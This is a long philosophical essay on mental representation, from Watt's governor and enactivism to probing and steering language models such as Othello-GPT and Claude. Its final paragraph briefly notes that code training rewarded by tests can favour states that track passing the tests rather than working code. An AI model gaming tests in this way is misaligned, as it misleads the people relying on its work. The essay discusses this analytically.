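Price and Brandom make claims about words, but Rouse's remark about the brittlestar belongs to a different dispute. In that dispute, other philosophers and cognitive scientists claim that we can explain what animals, people or machines do without finding anything inside them that stands for things outside. Someone could accept either position and reject the other. If a creature has no inner signs, there is no link between them and the world to check.

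### The governor on a steam engine

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that a mind may work more like the governor on a steam engine than like a computer. He favoured *dynamical* models of cognition, which use equations to describe how several quantities change together over time.

A steam engine has to turn at a steady speed even when its load changes. James Watt achieved this with a device already used in windmills. The engine's flywheel turns an upright spindle. Two arms with metal balls on their ends hang from the spindle on hinges, and they swing outwards as it turns faster. A linkage connects the arms to the steam valve. Suppose someone disconnects a loom from a mill's engine:

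1. The engine has less work to do, so the flywheel and the spindle speed up.
2. The arms rise.
3. The linkage partly closes the valve.
4. Less steam reaches the engine, and the flywheel slows down.

If the flywheel turns too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens. In a simple version with the hinges on the spindle's axis, the angle θ between the arms and the vertical obeys the equation

d²θ/dt² = Ω² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − r · dθ/dt,

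where Ω is the spindle's speed in radians per second, g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arms and r depends on the friction in the hinges. The first term swings the arms outwards, the second pulls them down, and the third slows their movement. At a constant speed, they settle where cos θ = g/(lΩ²). Arms half a metre long settle at about 44 degrees when the spindle turns 50 times a minute, and at about 60 degrees when it turns 60 times.

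Van Gelder compared Watt's governor with an imaginary computer that does the same job. The computer measures the flywheel's speed and compares it with the desired speed. If they differ, it measures the steam pressure and calculates how much the pressure should change and how far to move the valve. Then it moves the valve and starts again. This computer needs internal symbols for speed and pressure. Van Gelder thought that nothing in the governor represents anything, and that cognition might work the same way.

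In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, Bechtel replies that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. Both philosophers take a representation to be a state that stands in for something else and so lets a system respond appropriately to it, but they disagree about whether the angle does this. Bechtel answers four arguments that it does not.

Van Gelder's first argument is that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel thinks the absence of the word proves little. A flywheel's speed cannot move a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to convert the speed into a form that the linkage could use. The arms register the speed, a fact so obvious that people leave it unsaid, though anyone explaining the governor to a beginner would start with it.

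Van Gelder also argued that a correlation between angle and speed would not be enough for the angle to represent the speed. Bechtel agrees, but points out that the governor involves more than a correlation, since the valve's movement depends on the angle and Watt designed it that way.

The third argument is that angle and speed do not correlate properly, because the arms lag behind the engine. If the spindle's speed jumps from 50 to 60 turns a minute, the arms stay near 44 degrees for a moment, and they control the valve even then. Bechtel regards this as a brief misrepresentation. A radiation alarm that has only ever given false alarms still represents radiation leaks, so a representation need not match its object all the time. The comparison is fair. The lag does affect how well the governor works, because if the arms respond too slowly, the valve overcorrects and the engine alternately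 races and slows down.

Van Gelder considered his fourth argument the deepest. The angle and the speed continuously determine each other, and he held that representation is "the wrong sort of conceptual tool to apply" to a relationship this intricate. Bechtel sees no reason why a state cannot stand in for something it also helps to change. A fuel gauge, for instance, is still about the fuel when a low reading leads the driver to fill the tank.

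Bechtel's replies succeed against the claim that the arms *cannot* represent speed. But someone who has the equation above, and another for how the engine's speed depends on the valve, can predict everything the governor does without using the word "represents". *Anti-representationalism and the dynamical stance* (2000) separates the claim that such systems contain no representations from the claim that scientists don't need to mention representations to understand them. The article gives reasons to think the first claim is false. The governor's arms could represent speed even if engineers had no need to say so.

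On either view, the governor keeps the engine steady without checking whether the angle matches the speed. An engineer who distrusts it can time the flywheel's turns with a watch, but the governor works without this check.

### Ramsey's test

If the governor's arms represent speed, many other things may represent something too. Bechtel himself notes that biochemists describe the molecule ADP as carrying the information that a fermenting cell needs more energy. William Ramsey thinks cognitive scientists use the word "representation" too freely. When he asked builders of neural networks in the 1980s how the parts of their models worked as representations, they often shrugged and asked what else the parts could be doing.

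In *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) proposes a test he calls the *job-description challenge*. Anyone who says that a state represents something must explain how it serves as a representation in the system. A theory of content does not explain this, because it assumes that the state already works as a representation and tells us what it stands for. According to Grush (2008), in a review of the book, Ramsey accepts that we can treat almost any system as representational but never have to. The question is whether doing so explains something we would otherwise miss.

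Ramsey thinks that mere detectors, which he calls *receptors*, do not qualify as representations. A receptor is a state that a certain stimulus reliably causes and that in turn causes something else. The frog's retinal cells are an example. For Ramsey, they are only a relay between the fly and the tongue, and we could explain how the frog catches flies without saying what their firing means.

Ramsey argues that a notion of representation loose enough to include receptors would include far too much else, such as an immune system's response to a disease. He also uses the example of a gun's firing pin, which *Representation Re-construed* discusses. The pin moves reliably when someone pulls the trigger, and its movement makes the gun go off. Dretske's requirement that a state have the function of indicating something may not exclude the pin, because gunmakers put it there to respond to the trigger.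 *Representation Re-construed* tries to defend the view that receptors represent by observing that scientists ascribe natural representations only to systems they construe as organisms. This explains why scientists don't ascribe representations to firing pins, but it doesn't answer Ramsey's question about what representing adds to being a relay.

Two kinds of state pass his test, and he finds both in older theories that treat the mind as a computer. The first kind is the inputs and outputs of a computer's components. If a machine multiplies by adding repeatedly, we can see one of its parts as an adder only if we take the signals entering and leaving it to stand for numbers. The second kind is the elements of an internal model, such as a family tree used to work out how two people are related. The lines on the tree have to stand for family relationships, or tracing them would not answer the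 question.

Ramsey uses two imaginary cars that drive themselves around an S-shaped track to contrast models with receptors. When a wall pushes in a rod on the first car, the rod turns the steering wheel so that the car veers away from that wall. The second car has a rudder that moves along a groove, like the peg in Cummins's toy car, and its front wheels turn with the rudder. Ramsey counts the groove as a representation of the track but does not count the rod as a representation of the wall. The second car gets round only if the shape of the whole groove matches that of the track, whereas the first only needs to react to one contact at a time.

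Many theories in neuroscience and many neural-network theories explain behaviour by receptors. Ramsey concludes that these theories have stopped being representational without their proponents noticing, and that they resemble the work of behaviourists such as Clark Hull, who also posited internal states between stimulus and response. If such theories are true of people and beliefs are representations, people may not have beliefs. Bechtel had objected that Ramsey's doubts, if sound, would threaten far more theories than the ones Ramsey was criticising. Ramsey accepted this and took it to show how widespread the confusion was.

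Grush finds a gap in this argument. Ramsey discusses internal models in his chapters on computer-like theories and discusses receptors in his chapter on networks, but the kind of representation does not depend on the kind of theory. Grush and some neuroscientists think the brain uses models like those in control engineering, which predict the result of a movement. These theories differ greatly from the older computational ones, yet the models meet Ramsey's standard for representation. The place cells a rat uses to work out a route apparently meet it too. Grush also expects that brains perform some tasks with representations and others without them, which seems more likely than a single answer for the whole mind. Ramsey says that whether brains use representations is an open empirical question.

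His test also needs a version for states that direct action rather than describe the world. Ward (2026) argues that such a state is a representation only if it can help bring about an outcome through different sorts of behaviour. For example, a rat's inner state might lead it to food by a short route, a long one or a detour around an obstacle. The angle of the governor's arms can only open or close a valve, so by this standard it would not represent the speed the engine *should* have, even if it represents the actual speed.

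If the frog's cells are only relays, they do not represent flies, food or small dark things, so the dispute over which of these they represent has no answer. The only thing to check is whether the frog eats. With internal models, the question of what is represented does arise, because a groove that matches one track also matches every other track of the same shape. A state that passes Ramsey's test therefore counts as a representation, but the test does not settle what it represents.

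### Covariation without content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin go further than Ramsey. They are *enactivists*, who understand cognition as an organism's activity in its surroundings rather than as information processing inside its head. They hold that basic minds, including those of animals and infants, have no content, and that the same is true of much of what adults do when they walk or reach for a cup.

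Their argument starts from the idea that a state with content presents things as being a certain way, which they may not be. The relation scientists find between brain states and the world is covariation, in which one thing changes with another. The number of rings in a tree trunk covaries with the tree's age, but the rings don't present the tree as being a hundred years old. Information in the sense of covariation is a respectable scientific notion, but it isn't content. If "information" instead means something that can be true or false, it is already content, so using it to explain content assumes what needs explaining.

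Dretske and Millikan add functions to covariation to allow for error. Hutto and Myin accept that natural selection can direct a frog's response at flies. But they think a frog that snaps at a pellet, like a heart that stops pumping, has failed in its function without being false. In Dretske's terms, they allow the frog's state a topic but no comment. They therefore accept that basic minds have aboutness but deny that they have content, although the two usually go together in other theories.

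The comparison with the heart is less convincing for honeybees. If a dance sends the watching bees 40 degrees to the right of the sun when the nectar is 60 degrees to the right, it misses by 20 degrees, and a different dance would have sent them to the nectar. Hearts have no comparable range of signals that vary with their surroundings. Millikan can say that this systematic variation turns a failure of function into a misrepresentation. Hutto and Myin could still reply that flying to the wrong place is only a practical failure, but they would then need to explain what more a simple creature could do to be wrong.

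Rupert's *Representation and Mental Representation* (2018) discusses another objection from opponents of inner representations, which is close to Ramsey's test. They claim that no naturalistic theory assigns contents that play any role *as* contents. They argue that a brain state's physical properties cause what happens next, and its supposed content adds nothing. Rupert defends causal and informational theories against this objection. Shea's answer is that vehicles have the causal effects, while content explains success and failure.

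According to Hutto and Myin, people begin to have contentful thoughts when they learn a language and take part in shared practices with public standards of correctness. When a child calls a cat a rabbit, her father corrects her, and eventually she makes claims herself and corrects other people's. One might object that a child without any contentful thoughts could not understand a correction. Hutto and Myin reply that she needs only to respond to people and things in the right way, which requires directedness but not content. Brandom faces much the same objection about his scorekeepers, and neither his answer nor theirs explains in detail how contentful thought develops.

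In *How Reductive Analyses Are Confused and How to Fix Them*, Salay (2021) accepts that people use representations to compare routes and make plans, but argues that these representations are outside the head and that the mistake is to posit inner ones.

On Hutto and Myin's view, basic minds have no content that could be true or false, so the only thing to check is whether an action succeeds. Only speakers make claims that need checking, and they learn to make claims partly by learning how people challenge and test them. A driver who reports that the tank is half full knows that someone may ask to check it with a dipstick. She doesn't need access to the fuel that bypasses all representation, because the standards for her claim come from the practice in which she learned to make it.

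### Absent things and illusions

The governor's arms are in continuous contact with the engine they regulate, but people can plan on Monday to catch a train on Friday. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio called such problems "representation-hungry" because the agent has to take into account things that are not there to affect it. Bechtel suggests that van Gelder may have meant to reject only the more sophisticated representations that these problems seem to require. Hutto and Myin can accept that people have such representations, since people who plan train journeys have language.

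Insects are harder to explain without representations. Dupre cites evidence that ants, bees and wasps can find their way home from places they have never been, and can recognise landmarks from new directions. The nest is usually out of sight. Salay replies that researchers have produced dynamical models even of mental imagery, which many people assumed required representations. So we cannot rule out a dynamical model of an ant. But that model would presumably need a quantity that tracks the nest's location while the ant is away. Van Gelder's best argument about the governor, that the angle and the speed constantly determine each other, doesn't apply to this quantity, because the nest is not affecting it at the time. The quantity is therefore easier to call a stand-in than the governor's arms were.

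Illusions pose a different problem for explanations without inner representations. A small object nearby can cast the same image on the retina as a large one far away, so the image alone doesn't determine the distance. Dupre explains that the visual system relies on clues such as texture. The tiles of a chequered floor look smaller and less distinct the further away they are, and a painter can use the same pattern to make a flat canvas look deep. It is natural to say that the visual system then represents a depth that isn't there.

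Hutto and Myin can say that the visual system is responding as it evolved to, and that any error lies in what the viewer judges. But a gallery visitor who knows that the canvas is flat makes no false judgment, and it still looks deep to her. Hutto and Myin have to describe this apparent depth as a tendency to judge or act as if the canvas were deep. Whether that is enough depends on how much the tendency explains. If texture, relative size and movement can all produce the same tendency to reach for something two metres away, the simplest explanation seems to be that they produce a common inner state about distance.

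Dupre turns this into a rule for when scientists should posit representations. They should do so only when an organism behaves differently in different surroundings, differences in what reaches its senses are not enough to explain this, and differences in more distant things do explain it. By this rule, the bacterium *E. coli* does not represent the chemicals it swims towards, because its movements depend strictly on what touches its receptors. Dupre's problem cases, colour vision and speech perception, suggest that a state's content need not come from its relation to something in the environment, though they don't directly support van Gelder or Hutto and Myin.

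### Egan's gloss

Frances Egan takes a position between realism about content and rejecting content altogether. She thinks a scientific theory of the mind includes a mathematical description of what a mechanism does, while talk of what the mechanism's states are about in the world is a gloss that helps people use and understand the theory.

Egan's favourite example is the neuroscientist David Marr's account of early vision. In a much simplified version, the input is a row of numbers for the intensity of light at neighbouring points on the retina, such as 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50. The differences between neighbours are 0, 0, 40, 0, 0, and the differences between those are 0, 40, −40, 0. The change from plus to minus marks the place where the intensity changes most sharply. In most surroundings, sharp changes usually occur at the edges of objects, so vision scientists say that the mechanism detects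 edges. But the calculation would be the same if the mechanism were in a world where nearly all such changes came from shadows, or if it processed sound. Egan therefore treats the word "edge" as part of the gloss, and only the calculation as part of the theory.

Egan does not eliminate representation, because the mechanism's inputs and outputs still stand for numbers. There is also the question of what makes a physical process perform one calculation and not another. On David Chalmers's account, which Egan (2012) discusses, the steps of the calculation must map onto types of physical state, and each state must cause the next as the calculation requires. This demands more than Newman's mappings, because the causal connections must really exist. Egan adds that we can see why computational explanations are not trivial only by considering how the organism uses the computation. Even the mathematical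 part of an explanation therefore depends on some facts about use.

On Egan's view, the gloss depends on the interests of whoever is giving the explanation. If two scientists are explaining different facts about the frog, one can say that its cells represent food and the other that they represent small dark moving things, and neither has to be mistaken. The scientists' purposes settle what the cells represent, just as the purposes of owners and users settled what the state of Dennett's coin machine meant. Salay classes Egan with Dennett because both regard content as useful for explanation but don't think it is really in the head.

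Salay also offers an argument in Egan's favour. A thought about Paris would be a different thought if it stopped being about Paris, but a group of neurons could lose its connection with whatever it supposedly represents and still play a part in how the brain works. Content therefore seems essential to thoughts but not to neurons, and Salay suspects that philosophers who attribute it to both are using the word "content" in two senses.

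A critic can object that a gloss is not optional if it leads to successful predictions. Mace and Roskies found that experimenters identify vehicles by assigning contents to them. Shea argues that we cannot explain why a rat takes so many different routes to the same food if we describe only how each neuron affects the next. Salay answers that this comparison is unfair because it compares content with only the most detailed causal account, and a dynamical model might describe the larger pattern just as well.

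People who throw darts while wearing prism glasses that shift their view to the right miss to the right at first. After enough throws, they hit the target again, and when they take the glasses off, they miss to the left. Suppose one scientist says the state guiding the throw represents a position on the retina, and another says it represents the target's position in the room. The second gloss gives us reason to expect that practice will restore the match between throw and target, while the first gives no reason to expect any change. Egan could put the relevant facts into the theory by saying that the mechanism adjusts its calculation until the misses stop. That is a complete explanation for someone who already knows how the mechanism learns, but scientists usually don't, and they can use the gloss to work out what to look for.

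Scientists therefore have less freedom to choose a gloss to suit their purposes in this case than in the frog's. An experiment can favour one of two glosses if they lead to different predictions. Egan can say that only our interests decide when the predictions are the same, as they are for *fly* and *food* in the frog's usual pond. In both cases, scientists have to find out how the mechanism responds when they change the target, the light or the glasses, but they needn't compare the gloss with a content hidden in the brain.

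## Testing what the internal states of language models represent

The internal activity of an artificial neural network consists of numbers, so researchers can record all of it, change any part and run the network again on the same input. Nobody can do this with a frog's brain. In some experiments, researchers can also find out the state of whatever the activity might represent without consulting the network. For example, an ordinary computer program can work out where the pieces stand in a board game. Even so, researchers have to decide what to look for, and several things in the world may fit what they find.

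A language model predicts text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It turns each token into a list of numbers and revises the list in a series of layers, drawing on other tokens in the text. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. In the first stage of training, an algorithm adjusts the model's connections to make the token that actually came next more probable. Chatbot developers then train the model further, often by rewarding the kinds of answers that people rate highly.

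### What a successful probe shows

A *probe* is a simple model that researchers train to read a chosen property off a network's activity. Suppose they want to know whether a model registers that the subject of "The keys to the cabinet" is plural, so that the next word should be "are" and not "is". They proceed as follows:

1. They run the model on thousands of sentences and record one layer's activity just before the verb.
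2. They label each record "singular" or "plural" according to the actual subject.
3. They adjust the probe's weights until its answers match the labels on most of the records.
4. They test the probe on records they held back.
5. They repeat the procedure on a network whose connections still have random values.

For each label, a *linear* probe multiplies each number in the activity by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The probability of a label with score *s* is e*ˢ* divided by the sum of the same expression for all the labels. If "plural" scores 2 and "singular" scores 0, the probability of "plural" is 7.39/(7.39 + 1), or about 0.88.

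A probe's high success rate shows that the activity contains information about whether the sentence's subject is plural. But the sentence already determines this, so a powerful enough probe could work out the grammar itself, just as the unrestricted alignment maps of Sutter and colleagues could supply the structure they were meant to find. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and compare the results with those from a random network.

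A probe may also find information that the model doesn't use. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) imagine a layer in which one half contains an accurate model of the world, but later layers use only the other half. A probe would succeed on the first half even though that half has no effect on the output. To rule this out, researchers have to change the activity and check whether the output changes. If they remove only the information about grammatical number and the model starts to write "the keys is", then the model was using that information.

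### Harding's three conditions

In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for saying that a pattern of activity represents a property. The pattern must carry *information* about the property, the model must *use* that information, and *misrepresentation* must be possible. Probes test the first condition and interventions test the second.

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe a test for the third. When the model wrongly continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is", researchers check whether the probe reads "singular" from the activity. If it does, they shift the activity until the probe reads "plural". If the model then writes "are", the original mistake probably happened because the model misrepresented the subject as singular.

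Millière and Buckner add that this test presupposes a standard of correctness. A wrongly set valve can also cause a bad result that disappears when someone resets it, but the valve has not misrepresented anything. To call the state "singular" an error, we need a reason to think its function is to register whether the subject is singular or plural. Teleosemantics supplies one for grammar, because training to predict the next token favours states that track this. Such a reason is harder to find for states that are supposed to be about cities or bridges.

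### The board in Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves such as "D6". Its training data included no description of the board, the colours or the rules.

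After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. It had not just memorised games, because the error rate rose only to 0.02 percent when the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with one particular move, about a quarter of all possible games.

They then trained probes to read from the activity whether each square was black, white or empty. A program that applied the rules of Othello supplied the correct answers. Linear probes misclassified at least 20 percent of squares. Slightly more complex, non-linear probes misclassified 1.7 percent in the best layer, compared with 26.2 percent when applied to an untrained network.

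To find out whether the network used this information, the researchers edited one disc at a time:

1. They gave the network the beginning of a game and chose a disc, say a white one, to turn black.
2. They changed the activity in small steps, *x*′ = *x* − α · ∂*L*/∂*x*. Here *L* measures how far the probe's reading is from the edited board, and α sets the size of the step.
3. They let the next layer run, then edited its activity too, because later layers tended to restore the original disc.
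4. They compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board.

Suppose a row contains an empty square, a white disc and a black disc, in that order. Black can play on the empty square and trap the white disc. If the edit turns that disc black, the move traps nothing in that row and is legal only if it traps a disc in another direction. If it doesn't, a network that uses the edited board should stop predicting the move.

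The researchers compared the legal moves on the edited board with the same number of the network's most probable moves. They counted an error for each illegal move in the network's list and each legal move missing from it. Over 1,000 positions, the average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These positions are a stricter test because they cannot have appeared in the network's training data.

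Othello-GPT therefore meets Harding's first two conditions. The edits are also a way to deliberately produce something like misrepresentation. The disc is white in the actual game, but the activity corresponds to a board on which it is black, so the network predicts illegal moves.

### Black discs or my discs

Linear probes had failed because researchers labeled each Othello disc by its color, not by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead. Their linear probes classified about 99.6 percent of squares correctly in the best layer, compared with about 75 percent for "black", "white" and "empty". The players alternate, so a state that means "mine" corresponds to black on one move and white on the next. A linear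 probe with fixed weights therefore can't identify black discs from that state on every turn.

These labels also made the edits much simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed whose disc was on a square by adding one fixed list of numbers to the activity in each layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly below the 0.12 they report for the earlier method. Erasing a disc in the same way reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

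The earlier probes had read the colours correctly, but only because they did part of the conversion from *mine* to *black*. So a probe can succeed with labels that do not match the distinction the network makes. Mace and Roskies pointed out that experimenters who study brains revise their labels for the same reason.

The network does not rely only on its internal board. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did. Simpler clues may be enough by then, because each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move as the game board fills up. Editing the internal board still changed the predictions late in the game, which suggests that the network combines several methods. Millière and Buckner report later research that describes a "bag of heuristics", a collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules. They also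 find no evidence that the network uses its internal board to try out future moves.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. When trained on the largest set of random games, each model produced an illegal next move less than 0.1 percent of the time, though errors rose to about 3 to 6 percent when the models had to produce two moves in a row. To avoid relying on probes, they looked for a linear map from one model's activity to another's, in some cases without specifying which states corresponded. They report up to 99 percent accuracy and conclude that the models had learned the layout of the board.

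This agreement is evidence that different networks find the same structure, much as agreement between air thermometers was evidence that they responded to the same thing. But it cannot show that the structure is about a board. Suppose children played a game with the same rules by putting apples and pears in 64 boxes and wrote down their moves in the same notation. A network trained on their lists would have the same states and respond to the same edits. In fact, a program generated the 20 million random games, so no discs ever moved. If Othello-GPT's states are about anything beyond the lists, they are about positions in an abstract game, and the origin of the lists does more than the experiments to determine which game that is.

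### Cities, dates and a bridge

In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that linear probes could read the locations of places and the dates of events from the activity of Llama 2 and Pythia models. This was striking because a sentence that mentions Tokyo does not contain its latitude, whereas a list of Othello moves completely determines the board. Later that year, Chen and colleagues intervened on two other models. When they pushed the activity for a city away from its real coordinates, the model became worse at naming the city's country. Pushing it towards the real coordinates helped only slightly.

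Simple counts of which words appear near each other contain a rough map of the world, presumably because writers often mention neighbouring cities together. If a linear probe could read the same map directly from these counts, finding it inside a network would show little about what the network had learned. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore call a world model *learned* only if no comparably simple function can extract it from the input. They think more work is needed to show that the maps of places and dates meet this condition.

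Since then, researchers have also looked for representations without choosing the property in advance. One method, the *sparse autoencoder*, rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few patterns from a very large set, and researchers examine what makes each pattern active. In 2024 a team at the AI company Anthropic found millions of such patterns in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses one that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It became active for descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", for mentions in other languages and for pictures. It reached its highest levels only for this bridge, though it also responded weakly to similar ones. When the team held it at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

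The tests with other bridges address the disjunction problem, since they count against the view that the pattern means *bridge* or *famous landmark*. The intervention shows that the pattern affects what the model writes. However, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, warn that researchers use "feature" both for such a pattern and for the thing it responds to, which confuses the vehicle with the content. They also point out that the method yields finer or coarser patterns depending on the experimenters' settings. They doubt that there is always one correct way to divide a network into parts. The right division may depend on whether someone wants to predict, control or explain the network.

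### Coincidence or the structure of text

When a network's activity matches the arrangement of cities or colours, the network may represent them, but Iwan Williams (2025) gives two rival explanations in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* The match could be a coincidence, since almost any structure matches something. Or the network could be exploiting the structure of *text*, which happens to match the structure of the world. For example, people may use "turquoise" and "navy" in similar contexts because the colours are similar, so the activity of a network that had learned only how people use the words would match the arrangement of the colours too.

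Williams adopts Shea's view that a correspondence gives a state content only if the system exploits it. The first thing to test, then, is whether later processing depends on the relations between states. He cites an experiment by Merullo and colleagues on how language models answer questions about capital cities. In certain layers, the network added a particular list of numbers to its activity, which changed the likely answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same list in other contexts, it often turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37 percent of cases. So at least some relations between states seem to affect the model's answers.

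The second thing to test is which correspondence explains the model's success, and the answer depends on what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" succeeds if its task is to predict text, because "Warsaw" is still the most likely continuation, but fails if its task is to answer truthfully.

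Williams decides between these tasks by looking at how the model was trained. Training on text alone rewards the likely continuation, whether or not it is true. When people rate answers for accuracy, training also rewards truth. A model trained only on text might still represent real geography to help it predict text. For example, it could imitate someone who is bad at geography by starting from the facts and distorting them.

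He proposes changing the model's activity in two ways and comparing the effects. Text often links Australia with Sydney and Nigeria with Lagos, although their capitals are Canberra and Abuja. Researchers could shift the activity to match the actual capitals more closely in one condition and the most commonly linked cities in the other. Improving the correspondence that the model exploits should help more than improving the other one.

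By this standard, the experiment by Chen and colleagues is incomplete, because they tested only the correspondence with real geography. They also scored the answers for truth, although their models had learned only to predict text. Williams's experiment would be a better test, but it might not give a single answer for the whole model, because an early layer could match the habits of writers while a later one matches real geography.

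### The octopus on the cable

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what any of it means. As Williams retells their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it breaks the connection and starts answering one of the islanders itself. Its replies are sensible, but it has never encountered a coconut in connection with the signal for "coconut", so it seems unable to mean coconuts by that signal.

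*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) traces this worry to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who in 1990 imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each word leads only to more words. A language model works with lists of numbers instead of words, but its states seem just as cut off from the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière separate this problem from the question of whether models understand anything, and ask only how internal states could be about the world without someone interpreting them.

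Their answer combines causes with functions. Coconuts affect what people write, and that writing affects the model, so the model's states can carry information about coconuts indirectly. Training on human feedback then favours states that help produce accurate answers. On a teleosemantic theory, those states can acquire the function of carrying information about the world, and they misrepresent it when they fail to perform that function.

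We can change the thought experiment to match. Suppose an islander asks how to open a coconut, tries what the octopus suggests and reports whether it worked, and the octopus keeps the habits that lead to reports of success. Some of its internal states would then persist partly because of facts about coconuts, even though it still receives only signals.

This is a good reply to the claim that text-only systems *cannot* represent the world, but it does not show which of a model's states do. Much of a model's structure comes from the first stage of training, and human feedback may leave a given state unchanged. Anyone who claims that a state has the function of tracking coconuts should show that feedback about coconuts helped to preserve it. Williams also notes that words often appear without the things they refer to, because people write about absent, imaginary and future things. Shea's theory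 allows a weak correlation if it explains success, but that explanation has to be found in each case.

### Whether a chatbot's words mean anything

A photocopier produces meaningful pages without representing what they are about. So a language model's outputs might have meaning even if its internal states do not. Philosophers have debated whether the outputs have meaning as a separate question.

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have meaning only when their producer has suitable intentions, and that language models have none. Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she thinks she sees a flying mammal, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. What she said seems to be false, so her intention must have determined what "bat" meant. That intention can consist in the fact that her concept of the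 animal, and not her concept of the cricket bat, explains what she said, so it need not be a conscious thought.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye claim that a model cannot have even an implicit intention, partly because it encodes "bat" in the same way whichever meaning is relevant. That is true of the numbers a token starts with, but Millière and Buckner explain that each layer then revises those numbers to fit the context. Activity for "bat" can therefore differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. Researchers could train a probe to detect the difference, change the activity and see whether the model's continuation switches to the other meaning. If it did, the model would have something close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye count as an implicit intention in Sita, though they could still deny that the state is a concept.

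Other philosophers deny that the speaker's intentions are needed. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen give the example of a student who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. If she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, though she knows nothing true about him. She refers to him because she got the name from a community that uses it for him. A model also gets its words from such a community. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a name requires an intention to keep its reference. Saul Kripke pointed out that someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor.

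Millière and Buckner survey several answers. Steffen Koch holds that a model's design takes the place of this intention, because developers build it to continue existing patterns of use. Jessica Pepp thinks mechanical repetition can be enough. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare models to cultural technologies whose outputs inherit meaning from human writing, but they see a difficulty when a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters and invents a name for part of it, because the name has no earlier use from which to inherit a reference. They suggest that the model might have the required intention if attributing it best explains the model's behaviour. This again raises the question of whether what Chalmers calls quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires are enough.

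Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its members wrote the same texts as English speakers, a model trained on those texts would have the same connections and produce the same outputs as one trained on English. They argue that the outputs therefore do not depend on what the words mean.

This argument applies Putnam's shuffling of referents to a body of training data. It shows that nothing inside the model determines what its words stand for, but those who appeal to the community already accept that. Dennett's coin machine likewise kept the same internal states when it moved to Panama. A photocopier would make the same marks in either community, but its copies would have English meanings in one and English* meanings in the other. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning,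 because a copier leaves the text intact. A language model recombines what it has learned, so the disagreement is about how much recombination is possible before the inherited meaning is lost.

They also explain why the outputs seem meaningful. If an ant's trail in the sand happens to spell a sentence, a passer-by can read it as English while knowing that the ant meant nothing. They think people read chatbots' outputs in the same way, and often learn something true by doing so. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, similarly compare the impression of a mind behind fluent text to seeing faces in clouds, and note that better performance could strengthen the impression without justifying it. But a chatbot, unlike an ant's trail, can answer questions about what it has written, so its success needs more explanation than a lucky pattern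 does.

### Images and tools

Many current models take images as well as text, and many run programs or operate websites, so they are no longer in the octopus's position. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, however, that pictures and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's states to be about the world. A model trained to judge whether a picture and a caption belong together might connect the word "coconut" with certain arrangements of pixels, but a sceptic can say that it has only linked one kind of sign to another.

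Images still help, because their errors have different causes from those in text. A photograph of a bridge depends on the bridge, whatever the photographer believes. If one internal state responds both to photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, the bridge is a plausible common cause, just as the fuel level is when a gauge and a dipstick agree. This is weaker evidence that the state represents the bridge rather than a perfect replica or the topic of the bridge.

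Unlike pictures, tools let a model act and find out that its expectation was false, which is the kind of error Bickhard thinks representation requires. When a coding agent changes a program and runs it, the result does not depend on anyone's opinion of the change. Training that rewards working code can favour states that track whether the code works. But if the reward depends on a set of tests, training may instead favour states that track whether the code passes the tests, which bad code sometimes does. The same problem arises with a frog that snaps at a pellet as it would at a fly.

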